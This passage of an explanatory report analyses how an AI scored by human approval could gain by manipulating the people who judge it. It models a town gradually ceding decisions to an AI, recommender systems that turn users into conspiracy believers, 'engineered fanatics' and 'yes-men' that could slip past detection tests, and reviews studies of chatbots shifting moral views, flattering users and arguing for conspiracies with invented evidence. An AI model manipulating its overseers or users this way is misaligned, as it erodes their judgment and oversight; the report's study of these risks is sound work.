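Telling an AI to settle for "good enough" has a different weakness. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that scores 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. It gains nothing from more water, but it can still raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent by building machines that keep refilling the cauldron. An AI that searches for any plan with a high enough score may also choose to build a maximizer, because that would be good enough too. According to MIRI's summary, a quantilizer would avoid this if building a maximizer is bizarre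 by the standards of its base distribution. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents.

### The price of a limit

So far the limit has stayed where it was. To see what an optimizer would gain by moving it, call the limit b, call the score f(x), and let V(b) be the best score available within the limit:

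V(b) = the maximum of f(x) over all x ≤ b

If the limit stops the AI while the score is still rising, the best choice is x = b. The best achievable score is then V(b) = f(b), and a small increase in the limit raises it at the rate dV/db = f′(b), which is positive. If the best choice lies inside the limit, a slightly higher limit changes nothing, and dV/db = 0. Economists call dV/db the shadow price of the limit, which is the most that a small increase in the limit would be worth per unit.

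| Limit b | V(b) if the score is x | Shadow price | V(b) if the score is x − x²/60 | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1 | 13.3 | 1/3 |
| 30 | 30 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 15 | 0 |

Going to the edge and gaining from moving it are therefore closely connected. An AI that stops at 40 only because of the limit would gain from a higher limit, while one that would stop at 30 anyway would not. If a unanimity rule set the limit at 20, both would gain from a higher one.

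If the score is x, moving only the middle resident from 40 to 50 raises the majority line, and so the score, by 10. The AI has reason to do this if it loses fewer than 10 points in the process, for example by taking effort away from other work.

Suppose the AI loses c points for each percentage point by which it raises one resident's limit. To move the line from 40 to 50, it has to raise one resident's limit. From 50 to 60 it has to raise two, and above 60 it has to raise three. If c is 0.7, the AI does best by moving the line to 50 and stopping. If c is 0.4, it does best by moving the line to 60, and if c is 0.3, to 100. A modest fall in c can therefore take the town from a small change to handing over everything. Real persuasion probably gets harder as people move further from where they started, which would make the change more gradual.

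Uncertainty changes the result for the AI that stops at 30. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the majority would refuse 30, and that a refusal scores 0. The expected score at 30 is then 14.25 instead of 15, so removing the doubt could raise the expected score by up to 0.75 points. The AI could remove it by asking the residents or by making them more accepting. Like Yudkowsky's cauldron-filler, it gains nothing from a larger share but can still gain by making its current share more certain.

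### When the judge's state of mind is part of the problem

In the town, persuasion was a single purchase at a known price. Real systems often act many times, and each action may affect how people judge the next. Carroll and colleagues model this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that makes a series of choices, has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule T giving the chance that an action leads from one state to another, and one reward function. The dynamic version is

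M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

Θ is the set of states of mind the person can have. T now gives the joint probability of the next state of the world and the next state of mind, so an action can change both. As before, each θ has its own reward function, R_θ.

The designer still has to choose which θ does the judging. One natural choice is to score every step by the person's state of mind at that step:

U = the sum of R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) for t = 0 to H − 1

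H is the horizon, the number of steps that count. Carroll and colleagues call this objective the real-time reward. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to optimizing it, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

In one example of what can go wrong, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. In his natural state, he rates being shown them at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once he believes them, he rates being shown more at +100. If the AI shows them at each of H steps, it gets −100 on the first step and +100 on every later one, for a total of 100H − 200. If it leaves him alone, it gets 10H.

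| Horizon H | Always show conspiracy theories | Leave Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

From three steps on, the best policy is to turn Bob into a believer. The sum includes Bob's initial objection in full, but his later approval outweighs it.

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about long horizons for a simple class of cases. The person has two possible states of mind, θ_old and θ_new, nothing happens by chance, and the change from old to new is irreversible. Write r̄ for the average reward per step in the long run. Suppose that for some policy π and some ε > 0,

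r̄(π, s′, θ_new) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ_old) > ε

Here s₀ is the starting state, s′ is the state just after the influence, and the maximum covers all policies π′ that never influence the person. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximizes the real-time reward influences the person. That is, if the changed person can be kept more satisfied on average than the unchanged one, changing them eventually yields more total reward. The influence loses some amount of reward, C, once, and afterwards gains more than ε extra per step, so it makes up the loss after roughly C/ε steps, however large C is.

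The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's case, because he recovers if the AI leaves him alone, but the arithmetic is similar. The first step loses 110 compared with doing nothing, and each later step gains 90.

Shortening the planning horizon prevents any influence that takes time to benefit the system, but Carroll and colleagues point out that some influence benefits it immediately. Clickbait raises engagement now and makes users disillusioned later, so a system that optimizes only one step ahead will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not.

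The theorem also doesn't show that the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, whose numbers are the same as Bob's. When she is tired and scrolling on the couch, she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her, but after a workout she is glad of the nudges and wants more.

An AI can also influence a person without argument. In another of their examples, a robot and a person cook together in a video game, where the person can carry onions or plates and comes to enjoy whichever task they do. Each dish needs three onions but only one plate, so a person who likes carrying onions has more chances to be pleased. A robot that maximizes the real-time reward could stand in front of the plates until the person starts carrying onions.

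### Fanatics and yes-men

An AI that can change its judges can also choose how to change them. Armstrong considers an AI that is tasked with satisfying human preferences and can change those preferences through propaganda, drugs or brain surgery. It could produce "engineered fanatics", people who care about whichever goal the AI finds easiest to score highly on. In this report's terms, that would shift the region of outcomes they find acceptable.

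Armstrong suggests testing for this by varying the AI's rewards and seeing whether people's final values vary too. Suppose the town's AI earns points for building whatever the residents want, either parks or bus lanes. If they want parks and it can't influence them, it builds parks even if the points for bus lanes are doubled. If it can influence them, doubling those points may lead it to make them want bus lanes. In an honest process, the residents' final values should hardly depend on the points the AI was initially given for each option.

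The test fails if the AI produces "yes-men", who agree to anything it suggests. Their region of acceptable outcomes widens without limit, so they are equally useful to the AI whether parks or bus lanes earn double. The AI would produce the same yes-men in both cases, and the test would detect nothing wrong. Another test is to have the AI propose something awful and see whether anyone refuses, but this works only if the AI can't tell that it is being tested.

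Yes-men, the judges who accept everything, suit many goals because enlarging the region of acceptable outcomes never lowers the best score available in it, whatever the score measures. An AI that treats acceptance as a limit can therefore do at least as well with yes-men as with any other judges, leaving aside the effort of changing the judges. Fanatics have an advantage only when the strength of approval counts, as it does with Bob, whose enthusiasm as a believer is worth 100 a step. So an AI that only needs permission has more reason to widen the region, while one that is rewarded for approval may do better by shifting it.

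### When there is nothing to gain

All of this requires an objective that measures people's approval after the AI has had a chance to influence it. If the town scores the AI only by its charter's fixed standard, raising someone's limit later adds nothing directly to the score. If the residents instead judge everything at the end, the problem gets worse. Carroll and colleagues note that the AI would then gain by turning Bob into a believer, even with a horizon of one step. They compare eight objectives, including these, and find some drawback in each.

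Another option is to score results instead of approval. *Position* (2026) argues that a system can game an approval score by producing whatever the rater rewards, but an outcome "cannot be flattered", so the only remaining gap is between the outcome and its measurement. For example, persuasive wording won't get a bad proof past a proof checker. This works where people already agree on what result they want. Bus delays are easy to measure, but measuring them doesn't settle how much of its government a town should hand over. Even when results are scored, an AI may still go to an extreme, as the energy grid example shows.

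The AI also needs some way to influence people that gains it more than it loses. A system that only sorts mail has few ways of changing anyone's values. For systems that talk to people all day, designers could try to restrict the influence itself. Kanwal and Tran propose using people's meta-preferences, their preferences about how their own preferences may change, to limit how far a system may shift them. The earlier reasoning applies to this limit too. If it holds the AI back, it has a positive shadow price, and the AI could gain by changing people's meta-preferences, unless the limit also covers those.

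The boundary can move as a side effect even when the AI has nothing to gain by moving it. Suppose the town's AI scores x, plans only one year ahead and never campaigns. Each year the residents get used to the share it has, and all their limits rise by two percentage points. The AI takes whatever the majority allows, so after ten years it makes 60 percent of the decisions. An AI that stops at 30 percent by itself would still make 30 percent of the decisions, however much the residents had come to tolerate.

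## How do people's standards of acceptability move without any AI?

In the last example, we assumed that the town's residents accepted a little more each year because they got used to what they had. We need to check whether real people behave this way. We also need to know how much judgments change for ordinary reasons to tell how much of a change to attribute to an AI.

### When bad cases become rare

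In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues asked 84 Harvard students to act as members of an ethics board. Each student approved or rejected 240 short proposals for experiments, one at a time. The researchers had used other people's ratings to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant, tell them it was a natural remedy for itching, and record their reaction when it made them itch. An unethical one was to have people lick frozen human feces.

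For half the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the other half, that share fell in stages to about 4 percent. As unethical proposals became rare, this second group became more likely to reject the ambiguous ones, while the first group's judgments hardly changed. The second group's concept of "unethical" had expanded, and the range of proposals they found acceptable had shrunk, without anyone arguing for stricter rules.

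This was the last of seven studies, most of which used simpler material:

| Study | People | What they judged | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 1,000 dots: blue or not? | Blue dots fell from 50 to 6 percent |
| 2 | 39 | 1,000 dots | The same, but with a warning that blue dots would become rarer |
| 3 | 91 | 800 dots | The same fall, with some people told, or told and paid, to stay consistent |
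| 4 | 37 | 800 dots | The fall was gradual for some people and sudden for others |
| 5 | 22 | 1,000 dots | Blue dots rose from 6 to 50 percent |
| 6 | 48 | 800 faces: a threat or not? | Threatening faces fell from 50 to 6 percent |
| 7 | 84 | 240 research proposals | Unethical proposals fell from 33 to 4 percent |

In every study but the fifth, the concept expanded as its instances became rarer. In the third, the chance of a $10 bonus for consistency reduced the drift but did not eliminate it, and instructing participants to be consistent without offering the bonus did not reduce it.

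One explanation is that people judge a case partly by how it ranks among the cases they have recently seen. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) discusses one such theory, range-frequency theory. When a third of the proposals are ethical, a third ambiguous and a third unethical, a proposal in the middle of the ambiguous group is worse than half of what a student reads. If the unethical share falls to 4 percent and the other two kinds split the rest equally, the same proposal is worse than about 72 percent.

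If this explanation is right, people should also become more lenient when bad cases become common. The fifth study found the equivalent with colored dots, where people counted fewer shades as blue once blue dots became common. But none of the seven studies made unethical proposals more common, so for ethical judgments the prediction is an extrapolation from colors.

Other experiments have mostly confirmed the result for colors. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) found it again in a preregistered online study of 51 people. A conference abstract, *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, reports two more successful experiments. In March 2026, however, a researcher wrote on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change* page, which invites new replications, that a student's attempt to repeat the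 first study online had failed. There is less evidence on moral judgments. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* (Devine, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) tested 60 younger and 60 older adults with both the dots and the research proposals, and found a weaker effect in the older group on both tasks. Levari also co-authored that study.

Lyu and colleagues also found that feedback can stop the drift. When they told people after each dot whether their answer was correct, the effect reversed, and people called fewer ambiguous dots blue as blue dots became rare. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who first did the task with feedback showed no drift when they later did it without feedback. But a research board has no answer key for the itching plant. Someone would have to write one, and that person's standards could drift too.

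Albrecht and Spektor note that such changes could be lasting changes in the concept or passing effects of what people have just seen. They also cite work that found such changes in judgments of women's body size but not men's, which suggests that they depend on what people already believe about the subject.

### Slow changes and sudden ones

Many people believe that we tolerate misconduct more easily if it worsens slowly. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) provides the best-known experimental support. In its first study, 76 people looked at pictures of a jar of pennies and decided whether to approve an estimate of its value. To approve, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed the estimate was within 10 percent of the truth. They earned 4 percent of each estimate they approved, so they had a reason to let high estimates through. But a computer checked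 one round in ten and fined them $5 if they had approved an estimate that was too far off.

Gino and Bazerman reported that, across four studies, people were more likely to accept inflated estimates when the rise had been gradual. Participants saw estimates of the money in a jar that always held about $10. One group saw estimates of about $10 for ten rounds, then a jump to $14. The other group saw estimates that rose by 40 cents a round and reached $14 in round 11. From then on, both groups saw the same estimates. Gino and Bazerman suggested that people judge new behavior against past behavior and often fail to notice slow change.

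Bazerman later took part in a direct replication of one of the studies, and it did not confirm the result. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report who handled the data in their joint papers, that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had access to the raw data.

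There is little sound evidence that people accept more from others when the change is gradual. Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes an experiment in which people cheated at twice the rate when their opportunities to cheat grew gradually. This fits the original claim, but the experiment measured what people did themselves, not what they accepted from others. In Levari and colleagues' fourth study, a sudden fall in the number of blue dots changed people's judgments about as much as a gradual one. That comparison doesn't settle the matter, because it had only 37 people in three groups and concerned colors.

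### From 20 to 80 in twelve steps

In theory, though, people who would refuse a large change all at once may accept it in small steps. Suppose the town's residents have no fixed limits. They accept any change of at most 5 percentage points from the present state and refuse anything larger. If the AI makes 20 percent of the decisions, they would refuse a proposal to raise its share to 80 percent. But they would accept 25, then 30, then 35, and after twelve steps the AI would make 80 percent of the decisions.

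Nobody deceived the residents, and they sincerely approved every step. At the end they accept anything from 75 to 85 and would refuse to go straight back to 20, so their region of acceptable outcomes has shifted rather than widened.

The example assumes that the point of comparison resets after every step. If the residents went on comparing each proposal with the original 20, they would stop at 25. People might also be somewhere in between, so that after each step their point of comparison moves only part of the way to the new state. If it moves by a fraction λ of the distance, the first step still adds 5 points, but each later one adds only 5λ. The share after n steps is then

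x = 25 + 5λ(n − 1)

| How far the comparison point moves after each step | Steps needed to reach 80 |
|---|---|
| All the way (λ = 1) | 12 |
| Half the way (λ = 0.5) | 23 |
| A fifth of the way (λ = 0.2) | 56 |
| Not at all (λ = 0) | Never; the share stops at 25 |

A memory that fades slowly therefore delays the move to 80 but doesn't prevent it.

A comparison that never fades limits how far the share can rise. Suppose a neighboring town still gives its AI 20 percent of the decisions, and the residents compare each proposal with a weighted average of their own present share and their neighbors' share. If the neighbors' share gets weight w, the town's share can never rise above 20 + 5/w percent. That limit is 30 percent with equal weights and 70 percent with a weight of one tenth. The town's own records could also limit the share if people kept giving the original 20 percent some weight. But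 if the neighboring town takes the same steps at the same time, comparing with it no longer sets a limit.

Fixed limits work too. If a majority also refuses anything above 40, as in the original town, the process stops after four steps, provided that the limit doesn't move. The residents could also ask for the whole plan at the start. They would then vote on a move from 20 to 80 and refuse it.

Whether people's comparison points reset like this is an empirical question. Levari and colleagues' results suggest that recent cases affect where people draw the line, but their participants judged one item after another in a single session. A town that changes its government over ten years has newspapers, elections and people who remember how things used to be, all of which could slow a reset. It also has new residents, who have no memory of the old government to compare with the new one.

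### When a technology changes the standard

New technology is one common reason for a point of comparison to change. Philosophers of technology such as Tsjalling Swierstra call it technomoral change when a technology alters the moral norms by which people later judge it. John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra describe several ways this can happen. A technology can give people new options or make old ones easier, change their relationships and who has power over whom, and change how they see a situation.

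The mechanical ventilator, for example, led doctors to reconsider when a patient is dead. They used to pronounce people dead when their heartbeat and breathing had stopped for good. By the 1960s, ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. By the old standard such a patient was alive, so a surgeon who removed the beating heart would be killing someone. The first human heart transplant, in December 1967, made the question urgent. In August 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death, arguing that these patients were a burden on their families and on hospitals, and that the old criteria could lead to controversy over obtaining organs for transplants.

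Over the following decades, many countries accepted a criterion for death based on the brain. Ventilators created most of the need for this criterion, and doctors now use it to decide when they may switch one off. Most people today accept removing a beating heart from a donor, which the earlier standard counted as killing.

The moral rule itself seems not to have changed. People thought it wrong to kill a patient for organs in 1950, and they still think so. But the line between the living and the dead moved, and the boundary of acceptable outcomes moved with it, so the same operation went from unacceptable to acceptable.

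Ventilators alone did not determine whether a country accepted brain death. The surgeon who performed Japan's first heart transplant in 1968 faced a murder investigation, which ended without charges, and Japanese law did not allow transplants from brain-dead donors until 1997. Both countries had ventilators, but their institutions and public debates differed. Historical cases like this have no control group, so we can't say how much of the change the technology caused.

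Such changes are easier to recognize afterwards than to predict. David Collingridge pointed out that a new technology is easy to change before its effects are known and hard to change afterwards. Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek add that, early on, nobody knows how the technology will alter the values people will use to judge it. They studied online discussions of Google Glass, glasses with a camera and a small display, to see how people were giving privacy new meanings while the product was still new. They suggest studying changes in values as they happen, which requires less guesswork than writing scenarios about the distant future. Google stopped selling the consumer version in 2015, which shows that a technology can start a debate about norms without being accepted.

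### How steady are people's judgments otherwise?

People also change their answers when nobody has shown them anything new. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in things like years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past drinking. Each session had 60 choices, and six of them came up twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions, over up to two weeks, departed from their own most common answer to a repeated choice about 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the choice, and did so more often when the choice was hard.

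Moral ratings are unstable too. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* reports a study in which people twice rated the same six dilemmas about sacrificing someone to save others, six to eight days apart. On average, 49 percent changed their rating of a given dilemma, and 14 percent crossed the scale's midpoint.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found much more stability over a much longer time. In November 2023, people in many countries wrote a few sentences about how they wanted AI systems to behave. In September 2025, 530 of them saw their statements again, and 92 percent agreed that these still reflected their preferences. This was despite the share who used language models daily rising from 5 to 32 percent, and the share who had never used one falling from 19 to 2 percent. The wish for personalized guidance was the only kind of preference that became significantly more common, rising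 from 42 to 50 percent.

These findings are compatible, partly because the tasks differed. In the kidney study, people judged the same case afresh each time, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled so that they wouldn't recognize it. Kirk and colleagues showed people their own words and asked whether they still agreed, which makes it easy to say yes. Even so, 47 percent edited their statements. The average edit was about 121 characters, which Kirk and colleagues call small, though that is about one sentence in a text of two to five.

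Judgments about close cases also change more easily than general views. Suppose someone leans toward one patient by a fixed amount, and mood or inattention adds a random, normally distributed error to each judgment. If the lean is 1.55 times the standard deviation of the error, the person gives the opposite answer 6 percent of the time. If it is 0.84 times, this happens 20 percent of the time. Such errors could therefore produce the whole range that Keswani and colleagues found, even if people's values did not change.

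But they think some of the change was real. They fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and the models differed more the further apart the sessions were. Some people seemed to consider fewer facts about the patients over time. Their choices alone don't show whether they had decided on reflection that the other facts were irrelevant or were just getting tired.

People can also keep endorsing a general statement while changing how they apply it. The Harvard students would probably have agreed at any point in the session that a board should reject unethical research, yet some ended up rejecting proposals they would have approved at the start. So the fact that 92 percent of people stand by what they wrote about AI is good evidence that they still endorse the words, but weaker evidence that they would still accept and reject the same outcomes.

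Experiments on how an AI influences moral judgment need a comparison group that answers twice without the AI. Suppose 20 percent of people cross the midpoint on a moral question in the week after they talk to a chatbot. If the question is like the sacrificial dilemmas, about 14 percent might have crossed anyway. The direction of the changes also matters. If 7 percent cross one way and 7 percent cross the other, the share of people who accept the outcome stays the same. An AI that pushed everyone slightly in one direction could lead fewer people to cross the midpoint and still move the majority's boundary further.

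## How far have AI systems moved people's moral and political judgments?

A small experiment in Hong Kong nearly has such a comparison group. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral eight situations were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). In one, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. In another, a judge takes on a criminal case in which the defendant is a friend. People rated a situation, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the situation again.

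In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the situation and, without saying so, tried to change the rating. In the other four, it talked about something harmless, such as whether people prefer cats or dogs, so these rounds show how much ratings change without persuasion. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight situations again.

The direction of the persuasion depended on the first rating. If it was above 5, the chatbot brought up reasons for leniency, such as pressure on the wrongdoer or harm that could be undone. If it was below 5, the chatbot brought up reasons for strictness, such as harm the person had overlooked. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. For the 26 people who returned and had experienced both directions, the average ratings were as follows:

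| What the chatbot did | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Talked about something else | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Among all 47, arguments for leniency lowered the average from 7.48 to 6.98, and it was 6.81 two weeks later.

A weakness of this design is that the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, which is how ratings tend to move anyway. Someone who gives a situation an 8 may be in an unusually harsh mood, and will probably rate it lower next time. This regression to the mean would produce the same pattern as successful persuasion. The steady average in the last row doesn't rule it out, because that row mixes high and low ratings, whose movements can cancel out. The study's main measure of persuasion has the same weakness, because it counts a fall from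 8 to 7 as plus one eighth in the rounds with persuasion but as minus one eighth in the other rounds.

Teng and colleagues therefore split the ratings from the harmless conversations into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Neither group had changed significantly right after the conversation, but the ratings the chatbot argued about had. This is good evidence of an immediate effect.

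The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Two weeks later, the high ratings from the harmless conversations had also fallen significantly, and the low ones had risen slightly. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted, because the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed low. But the other high ratings had moved closer to them, so whether the effect lasted depends on how large the gap still was after two weeks, which the paper doesn't report. Its abstract also describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, although the ratings right after the conversation and two weeks later did not differ significantly.

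People also rated how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved. The chatbot had little consistent effect on these ratings, and they did not change significantly when it argued for leniency. Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likable and convincing as the harmless one, so Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware of the influence. Asking participants whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds would have been a better test.

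### Verdicts with and without reasons

Unlike the Hong Kong chatbot, the AI in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) stated its own verdicts. In the study, 165 people in Russia answered 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. One group answered alone. Another answered on a video call with six actors, who all gave the same prearranged answer. A third group heard an AI's answer, and a fourth heard the AI's answer with one or two sentences of justification, which might mention a principle such as minimizing harm. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors and the AI gave answers that most people would reject.

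On the study's conformity score, where lower means more conformity, the group with actors averaged 1.12, the group that heard the AI's reasons 1.23, and the group that heard only its answers 1.56. The AI that gave reasons therefore had about as much influence as the unanimous actors. However, the groups had only about 40 people each, too few to rule out a moderate difference. Without reasons, the AI had much less influence. In interviews, people who had heard only its answers tended to dismiss it as soulless or badly trained.

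An AI's answer without an argument may move people more on other subjects. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2025) had people judge whether a set of 12 faces was more sad or more happy, then showed them an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, people changed their answer about 33 percent of the time. Perhaps people readily believe that a machine can average faces better than they can, but want an argument before they accept its judgment about whom to sacrifice in a moral dilemma.

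In the group with actors, about 56 percent of people's spoken answers differed from the ones they wrote down privately, compared with 2.6 percent in the group that heard the AI's reasons. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI changed what people thought, while the actors mostly changed what people said. If so, the AI's influence matters more here, because a person who only pretends to agree hasn't moved their own boundary. But the researchers did not ask anyone again later to see whether the change lasted, and the AI was actually a set of recordings that an assistant played. The conformity scores also compare the three influenced groups only with one another, so they don't show how many answers the AI changed compared with answering alone.

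### Autocomplete and history lessons

An AI can also influence opinions while it helps with something else. In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published two experiments on this in *Science Advances*. In the experiments, 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an autocomplete tool that the researchers had biased toward one side (abstract in beSpacific, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*). The issues included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting by felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*).

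A survey after the writing task found that people's attitudes had moved toward the AI's position, by roughly half a point on a five-point scale according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions also had a stronger effect than pre-written arguments, which the researchers attribute to people coming to hold views they have helped to write. That can't be the whole explanation if, as Particle.news reports, opinions moved even when people did not accept the suggested text.

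An earlier experiment found the same kind of effect on a single topic. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some of them with a biased assistant.

Researchers deliberately biased these assistants, but Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, also tested the effect of a chatbot that nobody had asked to take a side. They had 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and the 1968 student protests that led to the first ethnic studies departments. Some people read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read factually accurate summaries that GPT-4o had written, either with no instruction to take a side or with a liberal or conservative slant. Everyone then answered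 questions about related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, no slant requested | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 |

The ordinary AI summaries therefore left readers a tenth of a point more liberal than Wikipedia did, about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones. This result is fragile, because the ordinary summaries had no detectable effect when Shu and colleagues looked at liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately. The study also covered only two events and measured opinions right after reading. It had no group that read nothing, so we can't tell whether the AI summaries made readers more liberal or Wikipedia made them more conservative.

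Karell calls the effects "modest" in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, but suggests they could compound if someone often goes to chatbots for facts. The experiment didn't test this, since each person read the summaries only once. Small effects could also matter if millions of people use the same model, because it would push them all in the same direction.

### Conspiracy theories

The outcomes people accept also depend on what they think is true. A person who believes that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control behavior will probably judge its policies differently from one who doesn't. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who was 49 percent confident in this theory. The participant's confidence rose to 99 percent after GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, then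 fell to 10 percent after a second conversation in which the AI corrected its false claims.

This was an extreme case from four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed the theory with an AI that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. The AI was free to lie except where the table notes otherwise.

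| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

A fifth model, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theories even when told to argue for them, and belief in them fell by 14 points.

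The experiments had no group that skipped the conversation, because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change in people who talked to the AI about something else. But the researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory, regardless of the person's first rating. Regression to the mean would affect both groups alike, so it can't explain why they ended up about 26 points apart in the first experiment. Teng and colleagues could also have ruled it out by randomly assigning their chatbot to argue for strictness or leniency.

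Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it roughly two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and hardly affected how well it debunked them. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often argued against the theory as it presented the facts. In the rest, it still had 64 percent of its usual effect, although the share of its claims that were false had fallen from about 23 to 6 percent. It could mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Checking an AI's statements one by one would therefore miss some of its influence.

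In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. If telling people the truth is a rough test of what the AI had changed, this suggests it had changed their beliefs rather than their standards. But the correcting AI also argued against the theory, which lowers belief even in people who haven't been deceived. The correction also came immediately. Someone who had believed the theory for a year, and had chosen friends and news sources to match, might be harder to persuade.

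In the fourth experiment, people wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking cut the share of people willing to publish a post supporting the theory by 23.9 percentage points. The three models that promoted the theories each raised that share by less than 9 points, which was not statistically significant, even though they had raised private belief a lot. People may be more careful about what they endorse in public, so counting only public statements could miss much of the change in private belief.

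### Does flattery make people more extreme?

An AI may influence people's judgments just by telling them they are right, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 11 AI models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The models said the writer was not at fault in 51 percent of cases.

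Cheng and colleagues then tested the effect on people. In one experiment, 804 people read about a conflict like those on the forum and an AI response that either took the writer's side or didn't, then answered as if they were the writer. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic AI. On a seven-point scale, people with the sycophantic AI rated themselves more in the right, by 2.04 points in the first experiment and 1.04 in the second. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise make amends, by 1.45 and 0.49 points.

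These are large differences for a single short exchange, but everyone in both experiments heard from an AI, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the sycophantic one. Suppose people would have rated themselves 4 without an AI, and the sycophantic AI raised this to 4.2 while the one that disagreed with them lowered it to 3.2. Most of the one-point difference would then come from the AI that disagreed.

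The best contrary evidence comes from an experiment that did include people who decided without AI. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,510 Americans each make ten decisions from a set of 30. For example, they decided how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how much of a contest winner's prize to pass to the loser, and how strongly to support a policy that would raise incomes but also cause inflation. People first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either at once or after talking for about three minutes to an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one.

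Conlon and Schwardmann measured polarization as the gap between the average choices of people leaning up, such as toward giving more, and people leaning down. Without AI, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot lowered the choices of people leaning up by 0.113 and raised those of people leaning down by 0.103, so the change in the gap was

−0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

The chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that the gap would grow. The results for moral decisions did not differ significantly from those for other decisions. Only one of the 30 tasks, about how much to pay for coffee, showed even a marginally significant increase in polarization.

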